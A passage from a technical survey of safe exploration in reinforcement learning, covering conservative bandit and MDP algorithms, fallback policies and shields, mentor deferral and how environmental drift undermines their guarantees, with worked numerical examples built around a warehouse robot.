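Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds this check to UCRL2, an established method for exploring an unknown environment. It works in episodes. An episode ends when the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, or when it is one step longer than the previous episode. Each episode begins as follows:

1. Build an uncertainty set from intervals around the estimated rewards and transition probabilities.
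2. Find the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any environment of the set.
3. Compute the lowest average reward that this policy has anywhere in the set.
4. Run the policy if the constraint holds when every exploratory policy so far, including this one, earns only its lowest average. Otherwise run the baseline.

The algorithm is therefore optimistic when it chooses a policy and pessimistic when it checks the budget.

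In the last step, the algorithm counts the total reward of a policy that runs for T steps with a lowest average of g as T × g minus the policy's span, which is the largest difference that the starting state can make to its total reward. It subtracts a span for every past episode, because the learner may have started each one in a bad state. Suppose the baseline has an average of 0.5 and a span of 1, with α = 0.1. Each baseline step then adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the allowed loss. The first 40 episodes contain at most 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps, which add 820 × 0.05 = 41. The spans of the 40 episodes take up 40 of that allowance, and the comparison with the baseline takes up the remaining 1. The robot therefore can't explore before it has taken 820 baseline steps, compared with nine rounds in the bandit.

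Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds at every step and regret grows as √T over T steps, as it does for UCRL2. The number of baseline steps can also grow as √T, whereas in bandits it grows at most logarithmically. With five states, two actions, αg = 0.05 for the baseline's average reward g, and travel times between states that add up to 10 in their formula, the upper bound on baseline steps is over four billion for a run of one million steps. The theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so it does not cover permanent damage, which is what designers of a physical system worry about most.

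The problem is easier if the robot returns to its dock after every trip, because the values of the trips then add up like the rewards from rounds of a bandit. The number of trips that follow the baseline then grows only logarithmically.

In the main experiment, the learner managed a simulated warehouse with room for six items and random demand. The baseline earned 0.565 per step, against 0.603 for the best policy, so there was little left to gain. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2's regret at first grew at the baseline's rate, then the algorithm explored and eventually behaved like UCRL2. It never broke the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, while UCRL2 often did, especially when α was small. The tested version recomputes the value of old policies from new data, which improves its estimate of the budget, but the regret proof doesn't cover this version.

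### A limit on every episode

A cumulative budget can become very large. A learner that must average a reward of 0.45 and has averaged 0.6 over 10,000 rounds has a surplus of 1,500. It could then get zero reward for the next 3,333 rounds without breaking the constraint. In a hospital, such a constraint would allow bad treatment of later patients because earlier patients had good results.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the constraint to each round separately, so that in a medical setting, for example, no patient gets a treatment expected to be much worse than the usual one. The learner can't use earlier gains to offset a later loss, so it has to explore in small steps. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) takes such steps by blending the baseline action with an exploratory one, much as a doctor might raise a dose slightly above the usual level. The blend can move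 further from the baseline if the designers accept a larger loss per round.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to problems with states. Each episode's policy must have an expected return of at least γ, a floor slightly below the baseline's return. The paper's algorithm, StepMix, builds candidate policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and then switch to an optimistic policy. It finds the candidate that switches earliest while keeping its pessimistic return estimate at or above γ, then mixes it with the one that switches a step earlier.

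Suppose a trip has 10 steps and γ is 4.5. A candidate that follows the baseline for six steps has a pessimistic return of 4.6, and one that follows it for five steps has 4.2. The two differ only in the sixth step. StepMix follows the second candidate in that step with probability (4.6 − 4.5)/(4.6 − 4.2) = 25%, which brings the pessimistic return to exactly 4.5.

With high probability, StepMix meets the floor in every episode, and its regret grows at the same rate as without a constraint. The constraint adds a fixed term to the regret. This term scales as 1/κ² when κ, the gap between the baseline's return and the floor, is small. In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, StepMix never fell below the floor and found the best policy, while an unconstrained learner fell below the floor early on.

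*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats larger problems, in which a linear function of known features describes the environment. Its algorithm also guarantees no violation in any episode, and it deploys a known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

### What each method assumes about the baseline

CUCRL2 and StepMix estimate a model of the environment, which is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. COPTIMIST, the algorithm in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023), does not need a model. It estimates each policy's return by importance weighting all past trips, with a cap on the weights. It chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate and runs it only if the pessimistic estimates of all the policies so far add up to at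 least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

As with the replacement tests, the past policies must sometimes have taken the actions that the new policy would take. The regret theorem also requires the baseline to be worse than the best policy. If the baseline were already the best and α were small, the check would never pass, but the learner would have nothing to gain anyway.

| Method | The limit applies to | What the method needs from the baseline |
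|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | Total over all rounds | Its expected reward, known or estimated while learning |
| CUCRL2 | Total over all steps | Its long-run average and span, known or estimated with extra caution |
| StepMix | Each episode | A policy that meets the floor, given or learned from a safe policy's records |
| COPTIMIST | Total over all episodes | Its expected return, known or estimated from past trips |

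### When an arm gets worse

All of these guarantees assume a fixed environment, and recent work often does too. For example, *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) assumes that the unknown reward parameter never changes.

In the bandit with a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, each round adds 0.45 to the total reward the learner must have earned. Suppose old data guarantee at least 0.45 for another arm, but its true reward has since fallen to 0.2. The learner plays the baseline for nine rounds and then switches to this arm, which would be safe if the guarantee still held. After one play of the arm, the learner has earned 4.7 and needs 4.5. After the second, it has earned 4.9 and needs 4.95, which violates the constraint.

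The learner doesn't detect this, because it still counts each of the two plays as 0.45. Suppose the old estimate was an average of 0.5 over 1,000 plays, with a margin of 0.05. New rewards of 0.2 lower this average so slowly that the check allows 39 plays. By then the learner has earned 12.3 instead of the required 21.6, and making up the difference takes 186 baseline rounds. With more old data, the check would take even longer to stop these plays.

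Wu and colleagues also give a version that works under such changes. They assume that the baseline's reward is fixed and let the rewards of all other arms vary arbitrarily between 0 and 1. When the learner checks the budget, it counts only the rewards it has received, not its old estimates. It explores only if it would still meet the constraint after earning nothing in the next round. In the example, it plays the arm once, has a total reward of 4.7, and then needs five baseline rounds before it can try the arm again. The constraint always holds, but the extra regret now grows as 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 in the example instead of 20. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

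If the environment changes only occasionally, the learner can look for the changes. *Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) studies arms whose average rewards jump at unknown times and stay constant in between. Its two algorithms restart learning when they detect a jump, and they don't need to know how many jumps there will be. Mukherjee reports that both satisfy the cumulative constraint, with regret comparable to that of methods for problems without the constraint or without changes.

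### Changing environments with states

For problems with states, researchers usually measure change by a variation budget B, the sum of the largest changes in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from each episode to the next. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that must keep a safety measure above a required level while the environment drifts. The algorithm restarts at regular intervals, discarding its estimates, and adds a bonus to new ones to account for changes between restarts. With 100,000 episodes and B = 8, it restarts every 250 episodes. Another version doesn't require knowing B, but its regret grows faster.

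The theorem guarantees "zero constraint violation", but this refers to the expected total over all episodes, so good episodes can make up for bad ones. If half of the robot's episodes have an expected cost of 1.6 and the other half 0.4, the average equals the cap of 1, and the violation is zero by this measure. The guarantee also applies only after more than 10⁴⁰ episodes, even with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a generous safety margin.

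Wei and colleagues also assume that in every episode some policy meets the requirement by some margin, so their theorem doesn't apply if the warehouse floor freezes and no route is safe. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) makes a similar assumption for one of its results, and its bounds on both regret and violations can become large when that margin is small.

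Stronger guarantees may be possible when change is slow. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) aims for zero violation in online learning with slowly changing constraints. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* compared constraints that adapt to the environment with fixed ones in 30 simulated runs under the strongest change tested. The adaptive constraints led to fewer violations and kept a useful level of reward.

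### When the baseline gets worse

If the baseline gets worse, the learner can stay within its limit relative to the baseline and still be unsafe. Suppose the robot's expected collisions may not exceed 110% of the slow route's, and the slip probability rises to 0.3. The slow route now has 1.2 expected collisions, so the rule allows 1.32, although the safety cap is 1. The robot would exceed the cap even if it never explored.

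The learner may also use an outdated figure for the baseline. Suppose the bandit's baseline falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while another arm gives a reward of 0.6. If a learner counts the rewards it receives but still requires 0.45 per round, its budget shrinks by 0.15 every time it plays the baseline. Once the budget runs out, it plays the baseline forever and never tries the better arm. Conservative UCB with a known baseline reward instead credits 0.5 for each baseline round, so its budget seems to grow while its real total falls behind the requirement. If the baseline improves, an outdated figure makes the requirement too lenient, as in the replacement tests.

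Some changes in the baseline's reward are harmless because they are predictable. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) lets the reward differ from round to round, as it might between weekdays and weekends. The paper assumes that the reward never falls below some positive level, and that the learner knows it in advance or can estimate it from a fixed relationship with observable features. Drift changes that relationship, so the learner would have to keep playing the baseline to learn its current reward.

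To stay within the safety cap as well, a system has to predict the harm its next actions will cause and switch to a fallback policy when the predicted harm is too high.

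## Handing control to a safe policy while learning

Fine-tuning changes the certified policy itself, so on its own it leaves nothing to switch back to. A system can instead keep that policy unchanged, train a second one, and check each of the second policy's actions before carrying it out. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, does this with a pessimistic fallback policy trained on recorded data or in a simulator. Learning doesn't change the fallback, so it can't invalidate the fallback's certificate, but drift can invalidate it.

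### The switching rule

At each step t, the learning policy proposes an action a in the current state s. SOOPER then computes

cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a)

and compares the result with the safety cap d. The cost so far is the discounted total that the system has already incurred in this episode. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action once and following the fallback policy from then on. If the sum is below d, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

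Suppose the cap is 1, the cost so far is 0.3 and the discount factor to date is 0.5. An action with a predicted cost of 1.2 gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9, so the learner may take it. A predicted cost of 1.5 gives 1.05, which exceeds the cap and triggers the fallback. The threshold is a predicted cost of 1.4.

The estimate leaves out the learner's later actions because the rule will check each one when it comes up. The designers therefore need reliable cost estimates only for the fallback policy, which never changes. The learner can be a neural network that changes constantly. It can also enter states that the fallback would avoid, as long as the budget covers the cost of getting out.

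The pessimism in Q comes from the penalty described earlier, which adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step. In the theory, that multiple is

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ,

where n is the number of state dimensions, σ is the size of the random noise in the environment, β sets the width of the confidence set, and C is usually the largest cost of one step. With γ = 0.9, C = 1, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the multiple is 540. An uncertainty of only 0.0001 at every step then adds 0.54 to the predicted total, over half of a cap of 1. A learner that applied the theoretical penalty in full would need an extremely accurate model before it could do anything except follow the fallback.

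### The safety theorem and a gap in it

The theorem of Wendl and colleagues that the cap holds in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ, rests on these assumptions:

- The noise in the environment is Gaussian and has the same size everywhere.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs vary smoothly with the state and action, and the designers know limits on how fast they vary.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie in every confidence set that the learner builds.
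- The fallback policy meets the cap in every model of the initial set.

The proof goes step by step. Following the fallback from the start is safe by assumption. After an action that passes the check, handing over at the next step is still safe because its expected cost is below d. Once the fallback takes over, it keeps control, so the estimate of its cost applies to the rest of the episode.

This argument has a gap when harm happens by chance. Suppose the warehouse robot knows that the slip probability is exactly 0.2, so there is no uncertainty to be pessimistic about. The slow route is the fallback and costs 0.8 in total. One fast step followed by the slow route has an expected cost of 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.88, which passes the check. If the robot doesn't collide, its cost so far is still zero, so the next fast step passes too. The robot keeps driving fast until it has a collision. Even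 if it then always switched to the slow route, its expected cost F would satisfy

F = 0.16 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.8) + 0.84 × 0.9 × F,

which gives F = 1.13, above the cap of 1.

The problem is that each fast step uses part of the robot's budget, but the rule makes that part available again if the step ends without a collision. The proof bounds the expected cost at the handover by the forecast from one step earlier. That forecast averages over good and bad outcomes, whereas the handover mostly follows bad ones. The argument works if actions have nearly certain consequences, or if the time of the handover doesn't depend on luck. Where accidents are rare and random, designers would need an extra margin below the cap or a budget that isn't restored after collision-free steps.

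### Planning that ends at the handover

The learner plans by simulating episodes in a model it has built from its experience. A simulated episode ends when the switching rule would call the fallback, and the learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that state.

Suppose one plan earns a reward of 1 in two steps and then triggers the fallback, which would earn at least 3 from there. The plan is worth 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.43. Another plan never triggers the fallback and earns 4, so the learner prefers it. If the best plan that avoided the fallback earned only 3, the learner would prefer to hand over control. In earlier methods of this kind, designers had to tune the final reward, and a bad choice could make the learner avoid the fallback however much reward it lost by doing so, or trigger it too soon.

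With this arrangement, the planning problem no longer needs a safety cap, because the rule for ending an episode already accounts for it. The designers can then use any standard learning algorithm. The learner can also try dangerous behaviour in simulation, where it does no harm.

Because the estimate of the fallback's reward is a lower bound, the learned policy, with the fallback available, earns at least as much in the real environment as it would in the planning problem with the true dynamics. This comparison does not account for errors in the learned model.

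### A bonus that widens the choice

At first, pessimism can rule out the best policy even when that policy is safe. In the worked step, suppose the rejected prediction of 1.5 consists of an expected cost of 1.1 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.4. If more data halve the penalty, the prediction falls to 1.3 and the sum to 0.95, so the rule permits the action. The learner can now run more policies, although the environment has not changed.

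A learner guided only by rewards might never collect these data, because the informative states may look unrewarding. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus to the reward of each simulated step, proportional to the model's uncertainty about that step. One part of the bonus encourages the learner to look for better rewards, and the other to reduce the uncertainty that triggers unnecessary handovers. The same uncertainty also raises the estimated cost, so the learner seeks out uncertain states only as far as the budget allows.

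Many earlier methods explore without any regard to reward until the safe set is large enough, and only then look for a good policy. Their guarantees cover the final policy and allow very poor performance before it. With a single objective for both purposes, Wendl and colleagues can bound the regret against the best safe policy over all N episodes. It grows at most as

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ measures how much the data could teach about dynamics of the assumed smoothness. The average shortfall shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which requires very smooth dynamics.

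Their proof divides the shortfall into two parts. The best policy would lose some reward if it had to run under the switching rule, because pessimism would cause needless handovers. The learner also loses reward by planning with an imperfect model. Both losses shrink as the uncertainty decreases.

Handing over control limits what the learner can observe, so the theorem requires the fallback to vary its actions at random. The regret bound contains a factor that depends on this randomness. With one action between −1 and 1, the factor is about 3,700 if the fallback's actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, and more than 10²¹ if it is 0.2. Both figures assume that the largest probability density of the best policy's actions is 1. Most operators would want a steady, predictable fallback, but the bound is then so large that it guarantees almost nothing.

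The quality of the fallback also limits the final policy. If the fallback has a higher expected cost than the best policy in some states, SOOPER converges only to the best policy that it can reach while the fallback remains a safe way out. Suppose a robot's shortest way to a loading bay crosses a narrow bridge. The designers never trained the fallback for bridges, and its expected cost from there would be 1.5. The robot won't learn to use the bridge, even if a skilled driver could cross it safely.

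### Simulators, recorded data and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with fallback policies from three sources. They compared it with SAILR, an earlier method that also ends simulated episodes at a handover, and with two standard algorithms that satisfy a cost limit only by the end of training. Every method started from the same policy.

In experiments on five simulated tasks, the fallback was trained in a version of the task with altered dynamics, and each method then learned in the real version. The largest cost during training was recorded, using averages over 128 runs. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. On every task, its reward matched or beat that of the other methods that did so. In a further test, the learner balanced a pole using only camera images, and it again met the limit and came close to the best possible performance.

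They also trained a fallback offline, on 2 million recorded transitions from a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals without entering hazards. It satisfied the constraint but could still be improved. SOOPER then improved on it online, outperforming all the other methods while still satisfying the constraint.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car, with 60 decisions per second and delays in both steering and position measurements. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five random seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the fallback, and the measured cost stayed within the constraint throughout.

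These results are good evidence that the method is practical, including on a machine whose simulator was imperfect. They don't settle the problem with lucky outcomes, because a pessimistic estimate usually leaves a margin that can hide the problem, and that margin shrinks as the model becomes accurate. The experiments also use undiscounted costs, so they test a slightly different constraint from the theorem's.

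### Is the fallback safe where it will be used?

The fallback must meet the cap in every model of the initial set, and designers can check this by computation, at least approximately. The set must also contain the real environment, and whether it does depends on how they built the set.

With recorded data, this again requires that the recorded process is the one the system will face. With a simulator, the set contains every environment that differs from the simulator by at most a stated amount, called the gap between simulation and reality. If the simulator has a slip probability of 0.05 and the designers allow a gap of 0.05, the set includes slip probabilities up to 0.1. The simulator can't show whether a gap of 0.05 is large enough, so the designers have to measure the gap in the warehouse or assume it.

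The experiments with altered dynamics test this assumption under favourable conditions. The researchers chose how much the deployment differed from the fallback's training, and Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback to be cautious about such differences. The environment did not change after deployment.

The theorem also requires the fallback to cost no more than the best policy from every state, including states that only the learner would reach. Only the claim about reaching the best policy depends on this condition. The safety argument doesn't need it, because the switching rule estimates the fallback's cost from the learner's current state. A fallback that behaves badly in unfamiliar states makes the learner too cautious, but the pessimistic estimate should keep the learner safe as long as the model assigns high uncertainty to those states.

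### The rule after drift

Suppose the model puts the slip probability at 0.1, but the floor has worsened and the real probability is 0.3. Even the fallback, the slow route, now breaks the cap with a cost of 1.2, while the model still predicts 0.4. For a fast step followed by the slow route, the model predicts a cost of 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, which is under the cap, so the robot keeps driving fast.

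The cost so far still offers some protection, because the system measures it instead of predicting it. A collision in any of the first four steps pushes the sum over 1 and triggers the fallback. A later collision adds a smaller discounted cost, so the robot may keep driving fast. The expected cost of the episode is at least 1.58, compared with 2.4 for driving fast all the time. The rule helps, but the robot would have done better to follow the slow route from the start.

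A perfect model wouldn't restore the guarantee either. If the model had the correct slip probability of 0.3, the first fast step would have a predicted cost of 0.24 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.32, and the robot would immediately hand control to the fallback, which has a cost of 1.2. The theorem assumes that the fallback is safe from the beginning of the episode. That assumption no longer holds, and learning can't fix this because SOOPER never changes the fallback.

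The model is also slow to learn about the new floor. The theoretical version keeps only models consistent with the data from every episode so far, so it never restores a model it has ruled out. If the old data allow slip probabilities up to 0.1 and the new data require at least 0.25, no model is left, which would clearly show that something had changed. The practical version gives no such sign because it trains neural networks on all the data together, and old records can hide the change, as they can in the replacement tests.

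The uncertainty estimate doesn't detect the change either. SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree after training on the same experience. The networks agree where they have plenty of old data, so the penalty is small where the robot has driven most often, even though the floor there has changed. Shields that re-estimate the dynamics from recent data, covered in the next section, address this part of the problem.

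If the worsening stops at 0.2, the fallback is still safe at 0.8, and a robot that switched permanently to the slow route would stay within the cap. The robot needs a signal to switch, which the designers can provide by comparing the fallback's predicted cost with its measured cost in the episodes when it takes over. However, a learner that rarely hands over control will produce few such episodes.

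### Recovery from foreseeable failures

A robot arm can fail in ways that only a person can fix, for example by breaking a glass or pushing an object out of reach. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) designed a fallback for such failures, called FARL. It handles dangers that develop within a few steps and hands control back as soon as they pass.

The method uses three kinds of demonstration before deployment. Recordings of successful work train the task policy, recordings of escapes from near-failures train a recovery policy, and recordings of both successes and failures train a world model that predicts the next few steps. During deployment, the method uses the world model to predict what would follow the task policy's proposed action and adds up the predicted chances of failure, discounting later steps. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action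 instead.

Suppose the predicted chances of failure over three steps are 2%, 5% and 10%, and the discount is 0.9. The discounted total is 0.02 + 0.045 + 0.081 = 0.146. This exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the recovery policy takes the next action. The task policy learns from the resulting experience, including the recovery actions, and may get control back at the following step.

Li and colleagues tested FARL in simulation and on a real robot arm with three tasks. The arm had to push fragile objects without hitting a wall, push objects past a moving obstacle, and play a form of football without sending the ball out of bounds. On average, FARL caused 73.1% fewer failures that needed a person's help than ordinary fine-tuning did during real-world learning, and it raised performance by 11.3%. This saves a lot of labour, but the remaining failures are still too many for tasks where even one matters,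 such as handling glass.

Their theorem concerns the speed of learning and offers no limit on harm. It compares FARL with ordinary fine-tuning and finds an extra improvement of at least

p × δ × (1 − ε) − (a term proportional to ε),

where p is how often the task policy proposes a risky action, ε is how often the recovery policy fails to give a safe one, and δ here is how much better safe actions are than risky ones for the task itself. With p = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the first part is 0.095. The theorem requires δ to be positive. This is plausible for an arm that can't finish its task with a broken object, and false for the warehouse robot, which delivers more parcels on the riskier route.

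FARL is weaker than SOOPER's rule in one respect, because its threshold covers only a short period and does not count harm already done. An arm could repeatedly take a 9% risk without triggering recovery at a 10% threshold. But FARL's world model only has to be right about the near future, which is easier to learn than the cost of a whole episode. In FARL's experiments, a short look ahead was enough for the tasks tested.

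They keep the recovery policy and the world model frozen during deployment because there are too few failures to learn from. If the arm's grip weakens, or someone replaces the plastic cups with thinner glass, the world model will keep predicting the old chances of failure. The task policy would adapt, but the recovery policy and world model meant to protect it would not.

### A backup that learns too

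*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a method that learns its backup policy instead of using a fixed one. ProSh trains a cost critic to estimate the lowest total cost that any policy could achieve after each action. In each state, the backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate, so it changes as the critic learns. The method needs neither a model of the environment nor a certified policy to start from.

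ProSh also tracks the budget differently, by making the remaining budget part of the state. The learner assigns a share of it to each action it might take. If the shares are too large on average, a shield mixes in the backup action until the average fits the remaining budget. Suppose the remaining budget is 0.5, the learner's preferred behaviour needs 0.8 and the backup needs 0.2. Ignoring the discount, the shield gives each a probability of one half, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

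Mixing lets the learner use risky actions that a yes-or-no check would always rule out. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, another has neither reward nor cost, and the cap is 0.5. Under SOOPER's rule, the learner would never take the rewarding action. A policy that chooses it half the time has an average cost of 0.5, which meets the cap, and an average reward of 0.5. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar example to argue for budgets in expectation.

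Their accounting also avoids the refund after good luck. When the system reaches a state, its new budget depends on the estimated minimum cost from that state, so a lucky outcome lowers both. For the robot that knows the slip probability is 0.2, the slow route uses 0.8 of the cap, which leaves 0.2 for fast driving. The first three fast steps would add 0.08, 0.072 and 0.065, so the robot can take two fast steps and then a third with a probability of about 74%. It then has to follow the slow route whether or not it has had a collision, and its expected cost is exactly 1.

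Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected cost during training. The environment affects this limit only through the accuracy of the backup critic. They also prove that shielding doesn't exclude the best policy, but only for deterministic environments. On standard benchmarks, the method was safe during training and had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, even early on.

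The critic is most likely to be inaccurate at the start, when the system has little experience, and just after the environment changes. If the floor freezes and the critic still estimates 0.4 for the slow route when the true figure is 1.2, the shield will allow fast driving for which there is no budget. Unlike SOOPER, ProSh can learn a different backup. If people have moved into the slow aisles and the fast ones are now safer, the critic's estimates will eventually reflect this, and the backup action will change to match. Until then, the system has no certified policy. Designers therefore choose between a fallback that is trustworthy at first but may become obsolete and one that adapts but may be wrong at first.

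### Asking a mentor

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter hands control to its mentor. Besides its probability distribution over world-models, the agent holds one over models of the mentor. At each step, it decides whether to ask as follows:

1. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. Compute X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model, on a scale from 0 to 1.
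3. Compute Y, the agent's own pessimistic value, which is the best it can guarantee over its set of probable world-models.
4. Draw a random positive number Z.
5. Let the mentor choose the action if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

If X is 0.7, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 10% chance of asking the mentor. It asks more often when the mentor might achieve much more than the agent's own guaranteed value, and the mentor's actions then give the agent experience that a pessimistic agent would otherwise avoid.

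Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. This follows from their result that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, which they prove by contradiction. If the mentor's advantage persisted, the agent would keep asking, learn what the mentor's actions lead to, and include this knowledge in its pessimistic value, which would remove the advantage.

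The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. The agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

The unprecedented events in their safety theorem are those that a program of limited complexity could recognise from the agent's history and next action. For any such event E, there is a world-model that matches the true environment until E occurs and then gives zero reward for ever. No data can count against this model until E happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor, without anyone having to describe E in advance.

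The probability that the agent never causes E on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where β is the share of probability that the agent's set of models must cover, w is the initial probability of the true environment, and c is the initial probability of the model with the zero reward divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.9999995. As with the pessimistic imitator, so large a set may make the agent ask for help very often. A long period of mentor-led actions before deployment can raise w and reduce this burden. The agent remains a theoretical construction, since computing its beliefs is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

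### Who answers after a change

The falling rate of questions is harmless in the theory because the agent's models include the true environment with all its future changes. In the limit, every model in the set predicts the future correctly. A practical agent would have a narrower set of models. If they all assume that the floor never changes, the agent will become confident, stop asking, and carry on in the same way when the floor does change.

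The agent may start asking the mentor again if it can detect the change. Suppose new observations make its predictions unreliable, and its guaranteed value falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while its estimate of the mentor's value stays at 0.7. With Z drawn from the same distribution, the probability of asking rises from 5% to 25% per step. Until enough evidence builds up, the agent acts on its old beliefs.

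The theorem about unprecedented events helps only with changes that show up in the agent's history. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would avoid driving fast on a visibly icy floor because it has never done so before. If the ice is invisible, the history looks the same as on any ordinary day, and fast driving has a long record of doing no harm. Cohen and Hutter themselves point out that, in a changing environment, an action a mentor once took in some state may no longer be safe there.

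Someone must also be available to answer the agent's questions. If an agent has asked once a month for a year, its operators have little reason to keep a skilled person available, but a change in the floor could produce hundreds of questions in a morning. The mentor may know no more about the new floor than the agent does. The performance theorem guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor's value in the environment as it is, and the safety theorem does not cover events the mentor causes. At a slip probability of 0.3, an agent that defers to a mentor who always chooses the slow route would satisfy both theorems while exceeding the cap.

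## Tracking the change and renewing the guarantee

A fixed fallback policy protects a learning system only while the fallback's safety certificate holds, and drift in the environment can invalidate that certificate without warning. Designers can instead keep renewing the certificate, using fresh measurements to decide how much freedom to give the learned policy. This requires assumptions about how the system measures its environment and how much the environment can change between measurements.

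### Proofs with the numbers left open

In some systems, an expert can do the hard part of the proof before deployment. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, have the expert prove that a controller is safe whenever certain unknown quantities lie within unspecified bounds. The running system then fills in the bounds from its own measurements.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. A shield lets the learned driver accelerate only if the train could still brake in time afterwards. Braking from speed v at a rate b takes v²/(2b) metres. The train's real acceleration is θ times the commanded one plus a disturbance φ, and nobody knows θ or φ exactly. If the strongest braking command is B, the guaranteed braking rate is B times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ.

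Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the train is moving at 20 m/s. If the designers know only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 m/s² and the shield must reserve 400 metres. If measurements later tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.85 m/s² and the shield needs to reserve only about 235 metres.

The expert has to prove four things in a logic designed for machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion:

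- If the train can stop within the remaining track, it is safe.
- Every action that the shield permits keeps this true.
- At least one permitted action always exists, which for the train is full braking.
- Tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The designers set a total chance of failure they will tolerate, such as one in a million, and each update uses part of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² and an update uses 10⁻⁸, a bound based on one measurement needs a margin of 1.12 m/s², while a bound based on 100 measurements needs 0.11 m/s². A total of one in a million allows 100 such updates, after which the bounds stay fixed and the shield stops loosening.

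Feng and colleagues also prevent the learner from choosing only favourable measurements. Their system shows the learner which measurements exist but hides their values, and it never uses a measurement at more than one control step. With these rules, the train stays safe for its whole run with a probability of at least one minus the budget.

The theorem assumes that θ and φ stay constant. The shield replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so new measurements can make it more permissive but never more cautious. Suppose the shield's lower bound on θ is 0.9 and rain then cuts θ to 0.6. The shield still reserves 235 metres, but the train now needs 333 even with no disturbance. For environments that differ from one episode to the next, Feng's team resets the bounds and sets a new budget at the start of each episode. This doesn't help with rain in the middle of a journey, and the budgets add up,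 so 1,000 episodes at one in a million each allow a total failure probability of up to 0.1%.

Another of their methods comes closer to handling drift. On a track with unknown slopes, a measurement is most informative about the place where the train took it. If the slope adds at most 0.1 m/s² at one point, and this can change by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre, then it adds at most 0.2 m/s² at a point 200 metres further on. A designer could in principle treat time the same way and widen each bound as it ages, but would need to know the maximum rate of wear from a source other than the data.

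### When the safety rule changes

Sometimes the safety requirement changes while the dynamics stay the same, for example when a robot discovers an obstacle. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, build one shield in advance for each possible elementary requirement and combine them as the robot moves. With 20 possible obstacles, they need 20 shields instead of the roughly one million it would take to have a separate shield for every combination.

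The combined shield permits only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. This can leave some states with no permitted action, so the algorithm deletes those states and any action that might lead to them, and repeats until every remaining state has a permitted action. A new obstacle could still appear when the robot is already too close to it, so Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the sensors' range as unsafe until a new shield covers the robot's position. In their simulated navigation tests, the robot was always safe, and each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The guarantee holds only if the model of the robot's movement is correct and the obstacles don't move, so it would not protect a robot whose movement changes as the floor gets worse.

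### Margins from past errors

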